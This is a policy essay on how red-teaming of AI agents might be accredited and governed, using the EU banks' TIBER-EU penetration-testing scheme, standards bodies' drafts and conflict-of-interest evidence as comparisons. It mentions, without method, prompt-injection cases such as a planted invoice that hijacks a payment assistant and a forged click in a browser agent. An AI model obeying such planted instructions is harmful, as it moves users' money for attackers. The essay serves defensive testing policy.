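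TIBER-EU began as a voluntary scheme, and authorities can still choose whether to adopt it. But the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires significant banks to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). The EU (2025) wrote the detailed rules for those tests to mirror TIBER-EU's method, so a bank that follows the scheme can also meet the legal requirement.

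### A TIBER-EU test from start to finish

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the national authority, often the central bank, notifies a bank of a test in writing and assigns a test manager. The bank appoints a small control team, which runs the test in secret. The "blue team", made up of the bank's security staff and the outside companies that help defend it, gets no warning.

The bank has six months to prepare. It lists the functions whose failure would seriously harm it, usually no more than ten, and sets at least one "flag" for each system in scope. For the payment system, the flag might be to create a false payment order. The bank's board approves the scope and the authority validates it.

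The bank also hires an outside company to research its likely attackers and a team of testers, usually from outside the bank, to run the test. Both must be free of conflicts of interest. If the test manager finds that either doesn't meet the scheme's requirements, the bank normally can't sign a contract with them.

The research company spends four to six weeks gathering what a criminal could learn, such as leaked passwords and employees' posts about their work. The bank then selects at least three attack scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One can be a "scenario-X", which may use methods that nobody has seen criminals use yet. The testers take two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan, which the control team and the test manager both have to approve.

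The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets live systems. The testers can change their methods when something fails, but their contract should forbid blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so they can test the next layer of defence. They record every leg-up. The control team and the test manager get an update at least weekly, and the control team can stop the test at any time.

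The bank tells the blue team about the attack only after it is over. The testers have four weeks to write a report that includes the attacks that failed. The blue team writes its own report on what it noticed, and the two teams go through the attack together step by step. Once the test manager has assessed both reports, the bank has eight weeks to finish a summary and a repair plan that lists who is responsible for each repair.

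The authority then signs an attestation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the attestation gives the dates of the test, the length of the attack in days, the functions in scope and any that the testers left out. It also records whether the bank used its own employees as testers and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't rate the bank's performance, because the scheme has no pass mark.

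An authority in another country that needs assurance about the same bank can then accept this test instead of asking for a new one. If that authority took no part in the test but has agreed to share the results, the bank sends it the summary, the repair plan and the attestation. The test manager can invalidate a test for reasons such as foul play, gross negligence or a breach of secrecy. The bank may still finish the test for its own benefit, but it gets no attestation and other countries won't recognize the result.

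The attestation is more independent than it used to be. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020), the bank's board and the two companies the bank had hired signed it. The authority separately confirmed that it had overseen the test.

### Slow, secret and paid for by the bank

A test takes at least 62 weeks (26 + 4 + 2 + 12 + 18) if a bank uses the full six months for preparation and the full 18 weeks allowed for the reports, the joint review and the repair plan, and completes the stages one after another. The test manager also needs time to assess the reports. That is tolerable for a payment system that changes slowly, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and several models in between. On the banks' timetable, the authority would often sign an attestation for an AI assistant that customers no longer used.

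The schemes' record is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the reports are secret, the documents refer to each bank by a code name, and the attestation doesn't include results. Outsiders can't easily tell how often test managers invalidate a test, or whether tested banks suffer fewer break-ins. The ECB calls the tests snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. TIBER-EU is good evidence that authorities in many countries can agree on a procedure and accept each other's tests, but much weaker evidence that the procedure makes banks safer.

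Even under TIBER-EU, the bank chooses and pays the testers who judge it. Some of the best evidence on this kind of arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. For some plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

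The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a month of creative attacks. That probably makes the problem worse for agents, because a tester who wants to please the seller can choose weak attacks without falsifying anything.

### The state of the standards in December 2026

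The most directly relevant project is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming of AI systems and reporting the findings. Its companion, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, will cover the quality of systems that respond to written prompts with text, with red-teaming as one of the methods. Singapore announced the proposal for TS 42119-8 in April 2026. The case for it is that companies want comparable results, but the proposal sets no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. An earlier part of the series, from ISO/IEC (2025), adapts existing software-testing standards to AI in general.

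In the United States, NIST started its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas as industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences that focuses on agents. A shared vocabulary would help with claims about what a test covered, but it doesn't set how much effort testers should make or how they should count a success.

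NIST's AI centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name follows President Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence", reported in September by Leong (2026) in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. In October, the centre and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. The planted invoice falls outside that definition because an attacker told the assistant to pay.

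Europe has two finished documents that are relevant. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, the European telecommunications standards body's baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that make models. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Exceptions include one for companies that have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

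Private organizations have moved faster. Besides its guides for testers, OWASP has published criteria for choosing AI red-teaming companies and tools, which help buyers ask good questions but don't certify anyone. AIUC, a company that also works on insurance for AI agents, has a certification scheme for them called AIUC-1, which calls for outside testing every three months. An insurer that has to pay when an assistant is hijacked has a good reason to want honest tests, but a company that sells certificates also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep its customers.

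| Document | Status | Does it cover agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, testing AI in general | Final, November 2025 | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red-teaming | In development, registered in April 2025 | In principle, because it applies to all types of AI system |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, quality of text systems | In development, with a working group's draft | No, only systems that turn text into text |
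| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026 | Yes, as its main subject |
| US key practices for incidents | Version 1.0, voluntary | Yes, but mainly during training and evaluation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final, late 2025 | Only as part of AI systems in general |
| EU code of practice | Final, July 2025, voluntary | It covers models, not the products that others build on them |
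| OWASP's criteria for vendors | Published | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | In use since 2025, private | Yes |

No finished official document explains how the 400-person firm should test an invoice assistant. For now, the firm has to rely on industry guides such as the Cloud Security Alliance's and on whatever its contract requires.

### Four answers, compared with the banks' experience

**One option is to extend existing cybersecurity accreditation to AI red-teaming.** Sinha and colleagues come closest to this view, because they treat AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming and want one team to test the whole system. Majumdar and colleagues favor a broader definition of red-teaming, but also want AI testers to use cybersecurity's decades of experience with testing and reporting. Accredited companies already know how to keep clients' secrets, stay within an agreed scope and handle complaints. They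 would also be more likely than language model specialists to find ordinary software bugs, such as the forged click in Claude for Chrome.

The banks' experience supports only part of this case. TIBER-EU sets strict requirements for the companies involved and recommends certified ones where possible, but it also requires a minimum test length and a test manager, so its designers didn't think qualifications were enough. Existing exams also concentrate on breaking into computers. Someone who passed one years ago may never have had to measure how often an attack works, and the profession's long reliance on raw click rates suggests that measurement is a weakness. A useful new exam could require candidates to hijack a practice assistant, measure the success rate in fresh runs and write a coverage claim that the evidence supports.

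One option is **a separate standard for AI**, which ISO and the IEC are writing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue for a demanding one. They interviewed and held a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked specifications for top-tier AI red-teaming as the second most cost-effective way to improve AI security but did not include them among the ten most important, so they seem to have considered them a cheap improvement more than an urgent one.

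Three of the paper's 12 co-authors work for Irregular, which sells AI red-teaming and could profit if companies adopt the recommendation. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. It ran the exercises in which a misconfiguration let Claude models reach real organizations' systems. The paper discloses the commercial interest prominently, and the research organization RAND had independent reviewers check whether that interest had influenced the method or the conclusions. The ranking still comes from a survey of a small, selected group. Irregular's involvement is a reason for testing companies not to write the standard alone, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

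TIBER-EU is an encouraging precedent. Its common rules allow a bank that operates in several countries to avoid overlapping tests, and a company selling agents to customers in 20 countries would benefit in the same way. The rules mostly set who does what, for how long and with whose approval. They leave the choice of attack to the testers, and that choice is the part of AI testing that goes out of date fastest.

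**Regulators could run the tests.** EU lawmakers have chosen a similar approach for banks. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a law in 2025 that would make developers of the most advanced AI submit it to a government testing programme before release. A regulator doesn't depend on the seller for its next contract. It can also compare results from many companies and notice when several share a flaw.

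In TIBER-EU, private companies carry out the attacks, while the authorities supervise, approve and sign. The authorities still need at least one test manager and a deputy for every test, which is feasible for a country's most important banks but not for every firm that connects an assistant to its mail. A regulator could more realistically supervise one open-ended test of each widely used product that moves money, and leave ordinary testing companies to check each customer's settings. The process would need to be much shorter than 62 weeks.

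**One option is to wait, because the methods are still changing.** Current US policy leans towards voluntary rules that are easy to revise, though few people argue for doing nothing. In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, Leong reports. In October, federal agencies recommended independent testing of the most advanced AI, but that advice is also voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the agencies' ten practices.

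Experience with agents supports this position. A standard from early 2025 might have required AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which now rarely succeed against the strongest models. Sellers could have passed it and called their products safe. ISO's slow progress is also a warning, since ISO registered its red-teaming project in April 2025 and still hasn't published any text.

But the bank schemes show that rules can last while methods change. The ECB published TIBER-EU in 2018 and a major update in 2025, and each test in between could draw on new research into current attackers. There is therefore a strong case for delaying a mandatory list of attacks, but a weak one for delaying rules on permission, records or conflicts of interest. Waiting also has a downside, because buyers are choosing agents now and sellers are already advertising their test results.

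### Who pays, and who can stop publication

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to pay for tests of agents. Sellers could pay into a fund run by insurers or a customers' association. The fund would choose each tester from a list of accredited testers, pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and have another company repeat some of the attacks. Sellers could then no longer drop a tester for finding too many problems. A tester picked at random may know little about the product, so the fund should choose among those with relevant experience.

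Some sellers will want to test with their own staff, who know the product best. TIBER-EU allows this only in exceptional cases and with the test manager's approval, and DORA doesn't allow it at all for significant banks. A bank that uses its own testers needs a team leader and at least two others, all employed there for the past 12 months, and none of them may help defend the bank during an incident. An AI seller could follow similar rules for tests after each update and use outsiders for the test it advertises.

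The banks' model fits agents least well on publication. A bank has good reason to keep its report secret, and the authority reads it on the public's behalf. No authority reads the invoice assistant's report, and buyers need the results to choose between products. A seller that can veto publication could commission five tests and publish only the best result.

Recording each test before it begins would make that much harder. TIBER-EU's written notification does this privately, since the authority knows about a test before anyone knows the result. For agents, a public register could list the product, the tester, who is paying and the planned effort before the first attack, and later show whether the testers finished. The seller could still correct factual errors and ask for a delay while it fixes a flaw, but everyone would see that a report was missing. Some sellers might then commission fewer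 tests, but large customers could discourage that by requiring a registered test before they buy.

### Whether testers may speak to outsiders

In a TIBER-EU test, the bank is the testers' main contact, but the test manager can also talk to them directly. A tester who thinks the bank is hiding something can therefore tell the test manager. Most people who test AI products have no such contact, and those employed by the seller risk their jobs by reporting a concern.

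According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, but OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

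The public accounts don't settle who is right, but they show why a contract should name, before the test, the outsiders whom testers may contact without asking permission. For the invoice assistant, these could be the regulator, the company hired to repeat the test, and any vendor whose product has the same flaw. The contract should also list what testers must not share even with these outsiders, such as the firm's mail and other customers' data. A tester who stays within both lists should be paid in full, and a seller that objects to a conversation would have to identify the term the tester broke.
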